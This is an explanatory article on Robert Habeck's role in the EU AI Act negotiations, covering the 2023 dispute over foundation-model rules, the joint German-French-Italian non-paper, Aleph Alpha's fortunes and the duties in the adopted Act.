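# Robert Habeck on AI regulation and European competitiveness

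## What part did Robert Habeck play in the EU AI Act?

Robert Habeck, a German writer and former Green politician, was vice-chancellor and economy minister from December 2021 to May 2025. His ministry was one of two that led for Germany in the negotiations on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, the EU institutions agreed on its content in December 2023, and it has been in force since August 2024. In the last months of the talks, Habeck argued publicly that Europe needed its own AI companies and that strict rules on the most versatile AI models could keep such companies from emerging. In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for those models, and for a while it was doubtful whether the law would pass.

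In 2012, Habeck became deputy premier of Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, and its minister for energy transition, agriculture and the environment. According to his official CV, the Bundesregierung's *Dr. Robert Habeck*, his portfolio expanded to include digitalization in 2017. The Greens elected him party co-leader alongside Annalena Baerbock in January 2018, and he gave up his state office. He entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 2021 and that December joined the cabinet of Olaf Scholz, who led a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP).

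Habeck had been out of the economy ministry for three months when the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. He ran for chancellor in the February 2025 election, in which the Greens won 11.6% of the vote. From 25 March he was only acting minister, as German ministers are once a newly elected Bundestag has met. Katherina Reiche succeeded him on 6 May 2025, according to the ministry (BMWK). He then gave up his seat in parliament, and the federal returning officer's (Bundeswahlleiterin) *Veränderungen im 21. Deutschen Bundestag* lists his successor as a member from 1 September 2025. Taz's *Neuer Job bei Investmentgesellschaft* (2026) reports on his next business role, advising the Danish urban-development investor Urban Partners from August 2026.

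### Who spoke for Germany

Habeck's ministry shared the lead on the AI Act with the justice ministry under Marco Buschmann of the FDP, as BMWK (2024) explained when the member states approved the law. The ministry for digital affairs and transport, under Volker Wissing, also of the FDP at the time, handled the G7 talks on a code of conduct for AI developers. Benjamin Brake, a department head under Wissing, described this division of work to the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 November 2023 and added that the government spoke with one voice on AI regulation, according to the minutes (*Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung*, 2023).

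Because the German government presented a single position, it is hard to tell which parts of it were Habeck's. In the summer of 2023, members of the Left party sent the government a list of questions about its aims in the negotiations. The economy ministry sent the reply, Bundesregierung (2023), but in the name of the whole government, and on some points the ministries had not yet agreed. On whether developers of generative AI should have to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, the government replied that it was still coordinating its position. The German position on police use of facial recognition, another contested part of the law, was explained to the digital committee in November largely by a justice ministry official.

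Habeck was not alone in resisting rules for the models themselves. After a joint meeting of the French and German cabinets in October 2023, Scholz said that the two countries "don't want to affect the development of models in Europe", as reported in TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Habeck, a Green, shared responsibility for AI policy with two FDP ministers under a Social Democratic chancellor. A German government position is therefore good evidence of what he accepted and helped to defend, but much weaker evidence of what he would have proposed on his own. Only statements under his own name are adequate evidence of his reasoning.

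Habeck's personal role is clearest at two meetings in the autumn of 2023. On 30 October he met the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, and the Italian industry minister, Adolfo Urso, in Rome. The Ambasciata d'Italia Parigi's *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale* contains their joint press release, in which Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". On 2 November he stood in for Scholz among the heads of government at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain had called to discuss the most serious risks of advanced AI.

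Anna Christmann, the ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, told the digital committee that Habeck had pressed for the leaders' summary to mention AI's opportunities right at the start. Daniela Brönstrup, another of his officials, who had travelled with him, told the committee that he had raised the question of open-source models. She described these as a double-edged sword because they offer openness but can also give attackers a way in.

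The European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission settled the Act's wording in closed negotiations called the trilogue, not at either meeting. Germany has no seat of its own in the trilogue. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency, which was Spain in the second half of 2023, negotiates for all the member states and can offer only what they are prepared to support. A German minister therefore influences the text through Germany's say in what the presidency can offer.

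### A law about uses, and models without one

The Act takes a risk-based approach, imposing heavier duties on more dangerous uses of AI. It bans a few uses outright, including social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour. High-risk systems, including some used in law enforcement, must meet strict technical and organisational requirements. For low-risk applications, the Act requires little more than transparency, such as telling people certain things about the system. Legally, this is product regulation, in which the rules a product must meet depend on the purpose for which it is placed on the market.

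A foundation model has no such purpose. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) quotes Parliament's proposed definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. An example is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The developer trains the model once, at great expense, and other companies then build on it to make different products, which may include a tool for drafting advertisements or a system that helps decide who gets a loan.

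The final Act says "general-purpose AI model" where Parliament said "foundation model". A general-purpose AI *system* is a product built on such a model, with a user interface and perhaps some ordinary software, and it can also serve many purposes. GPT-3.5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system. Much of the press coverage in 2023 used "model" and "system" interchangeably.

A foundation model's risk class depends on whether the law classifies it by its actual uses or by its worst possible use. In the first case, the model's developer has no duties, and everything falls on the firms that turn it into products. In the second, every foundation model is high-risk, even if it is used for nothing more dangerous than advertisements. Supporters of rules for the models themselves argued against regulating only their uses. Bareis pointed out that a security gap or a bias in a foundation model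 can spread into all the applications that other people build on it. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argued in a report cited by TIME that some harm can happen before there is any application, for instance when a developer violates people's privacy to collect training data.

The drafts of the Act went back and forth between these answers. The Commission's original proposal had no provisions on the subject. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) recounts that the Slovenian presidency of the Council soon added an article that left general-purpose AI outside the law until somebody sold or used it for a purpose the law covered. Under the French presidency, in 2022, the Council reversed this, applying certain duties as soon as such AI *might* serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency,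 which followed, wanted such AI to meet all the duties of a high-risk system.

The member states adopted their common position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Germany voted for it but declared that there was still room for improvement. The government stated its reservations more plainly in August 2023, in an answer to the Left party. It wrote that generative AI has many uses and that classing all of it as high-risk would not be appropriate. It was still examining which requirements would suit such systems, but said they would have to be proportionate and workable along the whole chain from developer to user, and should not make companies in Europe put off developing generative AI.

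### The dispute of autumn 2023

Parliament had by then gone further than any of the Council presidencies. The version it adopted on 14 June 2023 (European Audiovisual Observatory, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*) included a new Article 28b, which set duties for every foundation model, whatever its risk class. Some in the Council thought this too broad, and at the trilogue of 24 October the negotiators appeared to settle on a two-tier compromise, with basic duties for all foundation models and extra duties for the most capable ones. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. TIME, relying on a Parliament official, credited the Commission, while Bareis named Parliament and the Spanish presidency.

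Spain presented a draft on 5 November. According to Kohn and van Neerven, it would have required developers in the lower tier to supply technical documentation of their model's capabilities and limits, and to show that they complied with copyright law. Developers in the upper tier would also have had to register the model in a public EU database, assess its systemic risks and undergo audits. Bareis also lists red-teaming before release, in which testers try to get round a model's safeguards or manipulate how it works.

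Under the draft, a provider that licensed a general-purpose AI system to a business for a risky purpose would also have had to name the possible high-risk uses and give the business the information it needed to comply with the Act.

The Council and Parliament still disagreed about where the upper tier should begin. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament thought the decision too important to leave to secondary legislation and wanted the criteria in the Act itself. Wherever the threshold was set, Kohn and van Neerven expected the stricter duties to affect mainly the leading providers, most of which were not European.

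This arrangement broke down in the second week of November. On 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's working group on telecommunications, several member states opposed any regulation of foundation models. Germany, France and Italy were the most influential of them. The next day the negotiators held a technical trilogue on foundation models. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives walked out together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate. They left about two hours before the planned end. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among them. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, he put the law's chances at that moment at "maybe 0% or 10%". A few days later he thought they were about even.

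Germany's change of position seems to have been only partly the sudden U-turn that Kohn and van Neerven describe. Its government had voted for a common position in 2022 and was now resisting a compromise that required less than Parliament's text. But it had told the Bundestag in August that its view on generative AI was still open, and Habeck had said in Rome, ten days before the working group met, that rules should apply where specific risks arise in application. On 15 November, with the talks stalled, Christmann explained the same position in more detail to the digital committee. The law, she said, should distinguish between developing a model and applying it, developers should have to be transparent and provide some general information, and the core of the Act should deal with applications.

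The three open disputes were foundation models, police use of biometric identification, and the division of enforcement between Brussels and the member states. Parliament's negotiators regarded them as linked. The last trilogue of the year was planned for 6 December, and a deal much later than February would have left too little time to pass the law before the European elections in June 2024.

### From Rome to the member states' approval

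- 30 October 2023: Habeck, Le Maire and Urso meet in Rome to discuss AI. On the same day the leaders of the G7 (2023) issue a statement on the Hiroshima process, their joint work on advanced AI.
- 2 November: Habeck represents Scholz at the AI Safety Summit in Britain.
- 5 November: The Spanish presidency presents its two-tier draft.
- 9 November: Germany, France and Italy oppose the regulation of foundation models in the Council's working group.
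- 10 November: Parliament's representatives walk out of the technical trilogue.
- 18 November: News emerges of a joint non-paper, an informal position paper, by the three governments. Rinke (2023), in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, reports on it for Reuters.
- 19 November: The Commission puts forward a new compromise text.
- 21 November: Negotiators from the three institutions discuss that text without reaching a formal agreement.
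- 6 December: The final trilogue begins.
- 7 December: Early in the morning the negotiators agree on provisional terms for general-purpose AI, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.
- 8 December: Parliament and the Council reach a political deal on the whole Act, the date in ERA Portal Austria's *Council and EP reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The announcement, the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), follows on 9 December.
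- 2 February 2024: The member states' permanent representatives in Brussels approve the Act unanimously.

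## What is Habeck's case for lighter rules on AI, and does it hold up?

Habeck made his case in short statements at press conferences and ministerial meetings, most of them in the autumn of 2023. Put together, they form an argument in four steps:

1. Europe's competitiveness depends on developing AI in Europe as well as using it.
2. Depending on foreign suppliers for such an important technology is a strategic weakness.
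3. Heavy rules on the development of AI can keep European companies from emerging.
4. The law should therefore regulate risky applications, and governments should help to mobilise capital for European firms.

Habeck's claims about dependence and capital have good support, but his claim that rules on AI models would hold European companies back has much less. Firms that complain about the AI Act mostly object to its duties for particular uses of AI, which is where Habeck wanted the rules to apply.

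### From the industrial strategy to the Digital Summit

Habeck presented his ministry's industrial strategy on 24 October 2023, the day of the trilogue that seemed to settle the two-tier compromise. In his foreword to BMWK's *Industriepolitik in der Zeitenwende* (2023), he wrote that Europe needs key technologies, and the skills behind them, at home because the world has become riskier. He complained that Germany had let dangerous dependencies become entrenched and bureaucracy become excessive. He also defended state support for industry, including efforts to attract chip factories to Germany, against critics who would leave these decisions to the market.

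The strategy's paragraph on AI is mostly about using the technology. The ministry expected large productivity gains and new kinds of business, such as designing and testing chemicals or medicines virtually. It promised to press for "innovation-friendly" European rules that would encourage investment, and hoped that trustworthy AI could become a European trademark and a competitive advantage for industry. If customers will pay for trustworthiness, some regulation may help European firms, a benefit implied by the strategy but missing from Habeck's later slogans.

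Six days later in Rome, Habeck said that Europe's competitiveness "depends crucially on whether we succeed in developing AI in Europe" and applying it across the economy. In a joint communiqué published by the Italian embassy in Paris, he and his French and Italian colleagues called for less red tape in projects that span several countries and for a stronger European venture capital market. They also welcomed plans for a European consortium that would develop language technologies and foundation models, with easier access to computing capacity and data.

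Developing AI is different from applying it, however. A German manufacturer can raise its productivity with an American model, and most of the gains in the ministry's strategy would also come from applying AI. The case for developing AI in Europe therefore depends largely on the danger of relying on foreign AI.

Habeck turned to that danger on 6 November, at a press conference on a large funding round for Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up building its own language models. According to The Next Web's *How Europe is racing to resolve its AI sovereignty woes* (2023), he called European sovereignty in AI "extremely important" and added, "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much." He did not name the suppliers he had in mind. When presenting the industrial strategy, he had said that a strong industrial base would make Germany less dependent on "autocracies"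 (BMWK's English version). The leading AI suppliers are American, so his argument must also cover dependence on an ally.

Habeck gave his best-known warning about regulation on 20 November, in a podcast by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association. He said over-regulation could leave Europe with "the best traffic regulations - but no traffic on the road", according to a report by the German news agency dpa in Qatar Tribune (2023). He wanted "sensible" European rules that focused on potential risks. He also said Germany must "trigger a real wave" of venture capital, so that companies and investors could find each other.

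By the spring of 2024 the EU had agreed on the Act, and Habeck's emphasis moved to red tape and investment in general. On 8 April he met Le Maire and Urso again, in Meudon near Paris. In their joint press release, the French Ministry of Economy's *France, Italy and Germany call to foster the development of green and digital technologies* (2024), he asked for fewer administrative burdens and faster permits "without sacrificing necessary protection standards". He named biotechnology, wind and solar power as key to Europe's sovereignty, but not AI. The three ministers jointly listed AI among the areas that deserved EU money, "from chips to computing capacity and large models". They also asked the Commission to cut companies' reporting duties by far more than the 25% it had planned.

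Habeck sounded less hopeful at the government's Digital Summit in Frankfurt that October. He warned that Germany was not the "navel of the world" in AI, and no longer was in any other field, according to heise online's *Digital summit*. Wissing, the digital minister, replied that it was not too late.

### What he said about risk

Habeck has said little about what could go wrong with AI itself. The main exception is his visit to the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where he raised the dangers of open-source models. He also pressed for the leaders' summary to begin with AI's opportunities, but that shows little about his own views. According to the minutes of the Bundestag's digital committee, Wissing's ministry had lobbied for the same emphasis before the summit, and Christmann described it as the whole government's line. She also told the committee that the effects of current models needed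 close attention, not only those of the more powerful models the British hosts had concentrated on.

The remark about open source matters more, because it fits badly with his preference for regulating applications. Anyone can download an open-source model and change it. If attackers can exploit this, as Habeck feared, a risk arises when the developer releases the model, before any company has built a product on it. A law that dealt only with applications would not cover the developer. Brönstrup reported that the scientists at the summit disagreed sharply over open source. Habeck had good reason to call it double-edged, since it also lets smaller firms build on models they could not afford to train.

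### Where a handicap could come from

The obvious objection to the traffic metaphor is that American companies such as OpenAI must follow the same rules in Europe as their German competitors. The Act applies to AI used in the EU, wherever its developer is based. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, made this point to journalists in January 2024 and compared the Act to the EU's data protection law. Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), the transcript of that briefing, also records him saying that authorities can fine a foreign company and ultimately shut it out of the EU market.

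European firms could still be at a disadvantage because they are smaller. Much compliance work, such as interpreting the law and setting up documentation, costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A large American firm can also earn money at home before it has to comply with European rules, while a start-up that begins in Europe has to comply from its first sale.

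Björn Ommer, a computer scientist in Munich whose research group helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, worried about this at the same briefing. He said large companies could afford to comply, but for small ones the regulation might become a "moat" that protected the incumbents. Many small firms, he said, feared they would need more lawyers than developers, though he called this somewhat polemical. His main complaint was that the law was vague. To raise money, start-ups needed to know what it allowed, but the text left much of that to later standards and guidelines.

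Hacker pointed to another advantage for established companies. In the near-final text, developers of new foundation models had twelve months to comply, while those with models already on the market had twenty-four.

But Hacker did not think compliance costs would stop anyone from building a foundation model. He called the costs significant but typically no problem for start-ups that develop advanced models, because development is already so expensive. He thought they were a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized companies, especially those with high-risk applications in fields such as medicine and education. This is a serious problem for Habeck's argument, because he wanted to regulate applications and spare the developers of models, and in Hacker's account many of the firms behind the applications could not bear the cost. If Kohn and van Neerven were right that the stricter duties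 in the rejected two-tier draft would mainly affect the leading providers, the draft would have spared most European developers anyway.

Both experts thought money and computing power more urgent. Ommer said that Europe depended heavily on outside companies for the specialised chips that run generative AI, which he compared to electricity and water. Hacker called for investment in the billions. He praised Germany's billion-euro fund for advanced and climate technologies, but founders had told him that applying for public money took so much work that a start-up would spend the grant on someone to administer it. Habeck therefore had a point about bureaucracy, but this example concerns funding schemes rather than the AI Act.

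### What companies reported in 2025

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, asked companies and civil society groups how they were coping with the Act. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose participants from organisations of different sizes and sectors, from small medical software firms to SAP and BMW. Two researchers then grouped similar statements from the transcripts into themes.

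Most interviewees supported the Act's aims, and many companies liked its risk-based approach. SAP preferred a single European law to the separate state laws emerging in the United States. The companies complained about how the Act was being put into practice. They did not know whether their products counted as high-risk, technical standards were late, and Germany still had not designated an authority they could ask. Some avoided high-risk products for this reason, and some reported that customers hesitated to buy AI at all.

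Several of these complaints support Habeck's worry about European competitors. Smaller firms said that they lacked the staff to work through the law, while large American technology companies could absorb the cost more easily. Customers also tended to trust big suppliers to comply. The forklift maker Jungheinrich said that Adobe and Microsoft offered a solid basis but that smaller vendors had major shortcomings. Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment software firm Empion made almost the same argument about models as Habeck. She said that nobody would regulate computers because someone might write a ransom note on one, and that regulating the underlying technology restricts innovation at its core.

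Most of the burdens, however, came from rules on applications. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale, overlapped by about 90% with the risk rules that German banks already follow. Medical software companies faced similar duplication. Merging the overlapping procedures would help these firms, but easing the rules for developers of foundation models would not.

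Weaker rules for models could even make matters worse for companies that build on them. A small legal technology firm said it had no real insight into how open-source models were trained, which made it extremely difficult to comply in high-risk uses. BMW raised a related problem with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a company's own purpose. A company that does this extensively can become responsible for duties that only the original developer has the information to fulfil. European firms that build on American models therefore have an interest in rules that make the American developers disclose more.

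These interviews show how organisations perceived the Act, not what compliance cost them. The duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so the companies were largely describing what they expected to happen. Civil society groups disputed the competitiveness argument altogether. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights organisation, asked "what kind of innovation, and for whom?" and argued that nobody yet knew how the Act would work in practice. But even he could imagine sparing smaller companies from strict enforcement for the first two years.

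### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha is the best test case for Habeck's argument, since he chose to make that argument at the announcement of the company's funding round. Jonas Andrulis founded the company in 2019. It was building a large language model similar to OpenAI's GPT-4, but for companies and governments instead of consumers. In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised "more than 500 million US Dollars" from investors led by the AI park Ipai, the venture arm of the engineering company Bosch, and Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl.

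Much less of this was investment in the ordinary sense than the headline suggested. The company later put the total at €470 million, according to The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package*:

| Component | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research funding | €300 million | 64% |
| Equity | €110 million | 23% |
| Order commitments | €60 million | 13% |

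Fortune (2024) reported that the research funding was a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, available only to a new research subsidiary. The grant averaged €30 million a year. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had by then secured more than €11 billion and had 1,200 employees, compared with Aleph Alpha's 61. Aleph Alpha's new equity was about 1% of OpenAI's funding.

In September 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models. Andrulis said it would focus on smaller ones for specific applications. *AI from Germany* (Lüber, 2025) explains the change in commercial terms, quoting the AI researcher Kristian Kersting, who said the real question was how to earn money with such models by turning them into useful products. Fortune also reported customer complaints and turnover among senior staff that year. When Aleph Alpha made the change, the AI Act had been in force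 for only a month, and its rules for general-purpose models would not apply for another eleven months.

Aleph Alpha's backers committed themselves in November 2023, when Parliament's strict version of the law could still have passed, which suggests that the prospect of regulation did not deter them. A simpler explanation for the retreat is that Aleph Alpha was much smaller than OpenAI, and lighter rules for models would not have closed that gap.

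Aleph Alpha continued to lose money after its change of course. Its consolidated balance sheet, *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, shows that its accumulated loss rose from €31.7 million to €65.8 million within a year. The company kept developing models, and in the autumn of 2026 it released Kolibri, a model for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

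By then Aleph Alpha was about to become part of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses and governments. The two companies signed an agreement on 16 September 2026. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the deal still needed regulatory approval and that the companies expected to complete it later in the year. The companies present the deal as a merger, but *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026) calls it a de facto takeover by Cohere. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg.

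Mistral, Aleph Alpha's French rival, has fared much better under the same law. In September 2026 it announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, according to Riehl. This shows that a European AI developer can attract large sums while the Act's rules for models are in force, although Mistral might have grown faster without the Act. Mistral also benefits from the concern about dependence that Habeck raises, since part of its appeal is that it is neither American nor Chinese.

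### How far a European company reduces dependence

The imbalance that worried Habeck was real. At the January 2024 briefing, Hacker cited a 2022 study that found 73% of large AI models came from the United States and 15% from China, leaving less than a tenth for the EU. Reinhard Brandl, a Christian Democrat in the Bundestag, had cited the same figures in the digital committee two months earlier, so the concern extended beyond the government. Hacker considered China an unreliable partner and, with a second Trump presidency possible, the United States only partly reliable. He and Ommer both compared the situation to Europe's dependence on imported gas and oil. Ommer said that when supplies run short, people soon stop talking about regulation and start making compromises.

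The comparison with gas also shows the limits of Habeck's remedy. A European company that trains its own models still needs chips and data centres, and Europe buys much of that capacity from abroad. Aleph Alpha's investors included the American chip designer Nvidia and, from 2023, Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Public money for computing power, which Habeck and his colleagues requested in Meudon, would address this dependence more directly than an exemption from the AI Act.

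Ownership can change as well. Aleph Alpha was still an independent German company five months after Habeck left office, but a year later it had agreed to join Cohere, a larger Canadian company. Schwarz Group has kept some German influence by leading Cohere's latest funding round, which sought up to 7 billion Canadian dollars (about €4.7 billion). Schwarz wants to run Cohere's models in its own cloud, and customers can also run them on their own machines, without an American data-centre operator. Cohere and Aleph Alpha promised governance safeguards to protect digital sovereignty when they announced the agreement (Cohere, 2026).

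Whether this arrangement counts as a success depends on what sovereignty requires. It helps if a country only needs a choice of suppliers and control over its own data. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, welcomed it as the birth of a "global AI champion". But it falls short of the standard Habeck set in November 2023, that Europe should have AI companies of its own, because Germany has given up control of the company he was celebrating at the time.

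## What did Germany propose for foundation models, and what became law?

In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models publish a document about each model and follow a code of conduct, at first without penalties. The EU instead adopted binding duties for these developers, further duties for the most capable models, and fines. Habeck still called the outcome a success. The basic duties require disclosures fairly close to those the three governments proposed, but the governments had opposed making disclosure a legal requirement and adding extra rules for the largest models.

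### The joint non-paper

Germany, France and Italy set out their position in a joint non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They supported the Act as a whole but read it as regulating "the application of AI and not the technology as such", so they wanted it to distinguish between models and general-purpose AI systems. They thought rules for systems fitted the Act's risk-based approach, because a customer can use a system such as ChatGPT for a specific purpose. For the underlying models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the time being.

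The compulsory part was the model card, which developers would have to write and make available for every foundation model. It would explain how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments gave as examples the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. They took these examples from what developers already did, and wanted the industry's best practice to set the standard. They did not mention training data or copyright.

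A governance body "could" help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies would have had an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the body would have made suspected violations public. At first, bad publicity would have been the only penalty.

Sanctions could follow only after an observation period, whose length the governments left open. Companies or the authority also had to observe and report breaches repeatedly, and the developer had to leave them uncorrected. Even then, an analysis and an impact assessment had to come before any system of sanctions. Only breaches of the transparency requirements counted, so a developer that published an accurate model card for a dangerous model would not have triggered this process.

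It is unclear how the scheme would have been mandatory. The governments wanted to follow Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged voluntary codes. A Reuters report carried in Euronews' *EU AI Act* described the commitments as voluntary but binding on the providers that signed up. The non-paper does not address developers that neither signed a code nor published a card.

### Why small providers should make the same commitments

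The governments rejected a two-tier approach in a single sentence of the non-paper, without giving a reason. Reuters reported their concern that a code binding only the major providers, most of them American, would seem to give smaller European providers an advantage but might lead customers to trust those providers less and buy elsewhere. The governments therefore wanted the same rules of conduct and transparency for all providers. Reuters attributed the idea of binding only the major providers to Parliament, although the text Parliament adopted in June 2023 covered every foundation model.

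The worry about trust was reasonable. In interviews two years later, companies told Hacker and colleagues that customers tended to trust large suppliers to comply. But the argument is hard to reconcile with Habeck's warnings about over-regulation. If meeting a standard makes a supplier more trustworthy, a standard that an authority enforces should help European firms more than one without penalties. Under a two-tier law, small developers could also have shown customers that they met the basic duties, and they could have met the stricter ones voluntarily.

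The governments may also have been thinking of firms that hoped to grow. In November 2023 Aleph Alpha still wanted to compete with GPT-4, and a company with that ambition would expect to reach the upper tier eventually. Neither the non-paper nor the Reuters report mentions this motive.

### Objections to leaving models to a code

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, disputed the premise that the risk lies in the application. At a press briefing by Science Media Center Germany on 7 December 2023, while the final trilogue was still running, she compared a foundation model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead, where it makes little sense to force every household to install a filter and leave the spring alone. Companies that build on a faulty model often cannot see the fault, let alone repair it.

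Wachter wanted rules for both models and applications, with duties for the developer, the company that builds the product and the user, each for what they control. The non-paper's defenders have no good answer to that. They could reply that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, but her proposal would make developers responsible only for what they control. Wachter also found the reply strange, since a technology with too many uses to assess would be high-risk by definition. That goes too far, because many of those uses are harmless.

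Wachter also doubted that red-teaming, one of the items on the proposed model card, could reveal much about a model's dangers. She likened it to checking whether a house is dangerous by questioning the doorman. Testers learn whether the model answers a particular request, such as how to build a bomb, but they do not see inside the model.

Philipp Hacker, at the same briefing, objected to self-regulation because a company can withdraw from it, as Twitter had done under Elon Musk. He also disputed the cost of compliance, citing an estimate by The Future Society, a non-profit, that a top-class model cost around €60 million to develop and that complying with Parliament's version of the Act would add about 1%, or roughly €600,000. The Future Society campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI, so its figure needs some caution, and the percentage would be higher for a cheaper model. Hacker thought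 Aleph Alpha and Mistral could manage compliance because the proposed rules mostly described what good developers already did.

Wissing had told Reuters that Europe needed to regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself, to compete in the "top AI league". Hacker used the same comparison to argue the opposite, saying that anyone who wants to play in the Champions League has to accept its rules.

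#### National champions

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist chosen to chair the expert panel that came out of the AI Safety Summit, questioned the governments' motives. The independent MP Joana Cotar raised his concern in the digital committee on 15 November 2023, three days before news of the non-paper emerged. According to her, Bengio feared that Germany, France and others wanted to torpedo the talks on general-purpose AI to support national champions such as Aleph Alpha. She asked whether his concern was justified.

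According to the Bundestag committee's minutes, Anna Christmann replied for the economy ministry that Germany was trying to move the negotiations forward and wanted them finished quickly so that companies had reliable rules. It also wanted the best conditions for developing AI models in Europe. She said that this was the government's position, "and no other". Cotar then asked whether the Germans had discussed the matter with Bengio at the summit. Daniela Brönstrup confirmed that she had spoken with him privately, but did not say what about.

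Christmann did not deny the charge outright, and she did not mention Aleph Alpha. Helping every developer in Europe is different from protecting one company, but Germany had so few developers of large models that the two policies would have looked much alike. The timing also gave Bengio's suspicion some support, since Germany opposed the model rules in the Council's working group three days after Habeck spoke at Aleph Alpha's funding announcement. But Habeck had already called for innovation-friendly rules in Rome, and the government had told parliament of its reservations in August. The company's interests and the ministry's general view both favored opposing the rules, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

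#### Amnesty and the AI industry

Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, accused the three governments of bowing to the technology industry. In a statement reported in ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), she called "innovation versus regulation" a "false dichotomy" that companies had used for years to avoid accountability. This is a fair criticism of Habeck's line about traffic rules without traffic, but less fair to the non-paper, in which the governments claimed that a risk-based law could preserve both innovation and safety. Callamard's examples of harm, including surveillance, policing and welfare, also concerned uses of AI, and the non-paper would have left such uses within the Act.

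Criticism from the German AI Association (2023), which represented more than 400 companies, was more awkward because the association was an ally of the three governments. It agreed that the Act should concentrate on applications, opposed a separate tier for models that used large amounts of computation, and considered existing copyright law sufficient. But most of its members were not developing foundation models. Many were small firms that built products on other companies' models and needed to know what those models could do.

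The association argued that without proper documentation, a firm using a model for a high-risk purpose would face expensive compliance work and a liability it could not manage. Large developers could offer to cover their customers' legal risk, but small European developers could not afford to, so customers would move to the large ones. The association therefore wanted a clear list of minimum requirements for model developers. On this argument, light rules could hurt the European developers that Habeck wanted to help and benefit large American ones.

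### The rules in the adopted Act

The final Act has the two tiers that Germany had opposed.

| | Joint non-paper | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Compulsory model card for each model | Technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model; public summary of training data |
| Copyright | No provision | A policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Most capable models | No extra tier | Model evaluation, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
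| Codes | The main instrument | A voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties |
| Supervision | A governance body could check model cards | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale |
| Fines | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers of open-source models do not have to provide the technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. Hacker had argued that the minimum standards should cover these models too. The exemption helps small developers but not companies such as the legal technology firm that told Hacker and colleagues it could not see how open-source models were trained.

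The upper tier depends mainly on computation. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A common estimate of that total is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The smaller model would also exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

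According to Hacker, Spain had originally planned a threshold of 10²⁶, which would probably have left GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time out of the upper tier. Hacker preferred 10²⁴. Both example models would be in the upper tier at his threshold but not at Spain's. The computation used to train a model is only a rough measure of what it can do, so the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier.

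### Habeck's verdict

When the member states approved the text on 2 February 2024, Habeck said that the Act would let Europe use AI's potential "without losing sight of the risks". He added, "This balancing act has succeeded." He promised to keep the structures lean as Germany put the rules into practice, but did not mention foundation models. In the same announcement, his ministry (BMWK) said that the obligations for these models were limited and as simple as possible, "not least due to the advocacy of the Federal Government".

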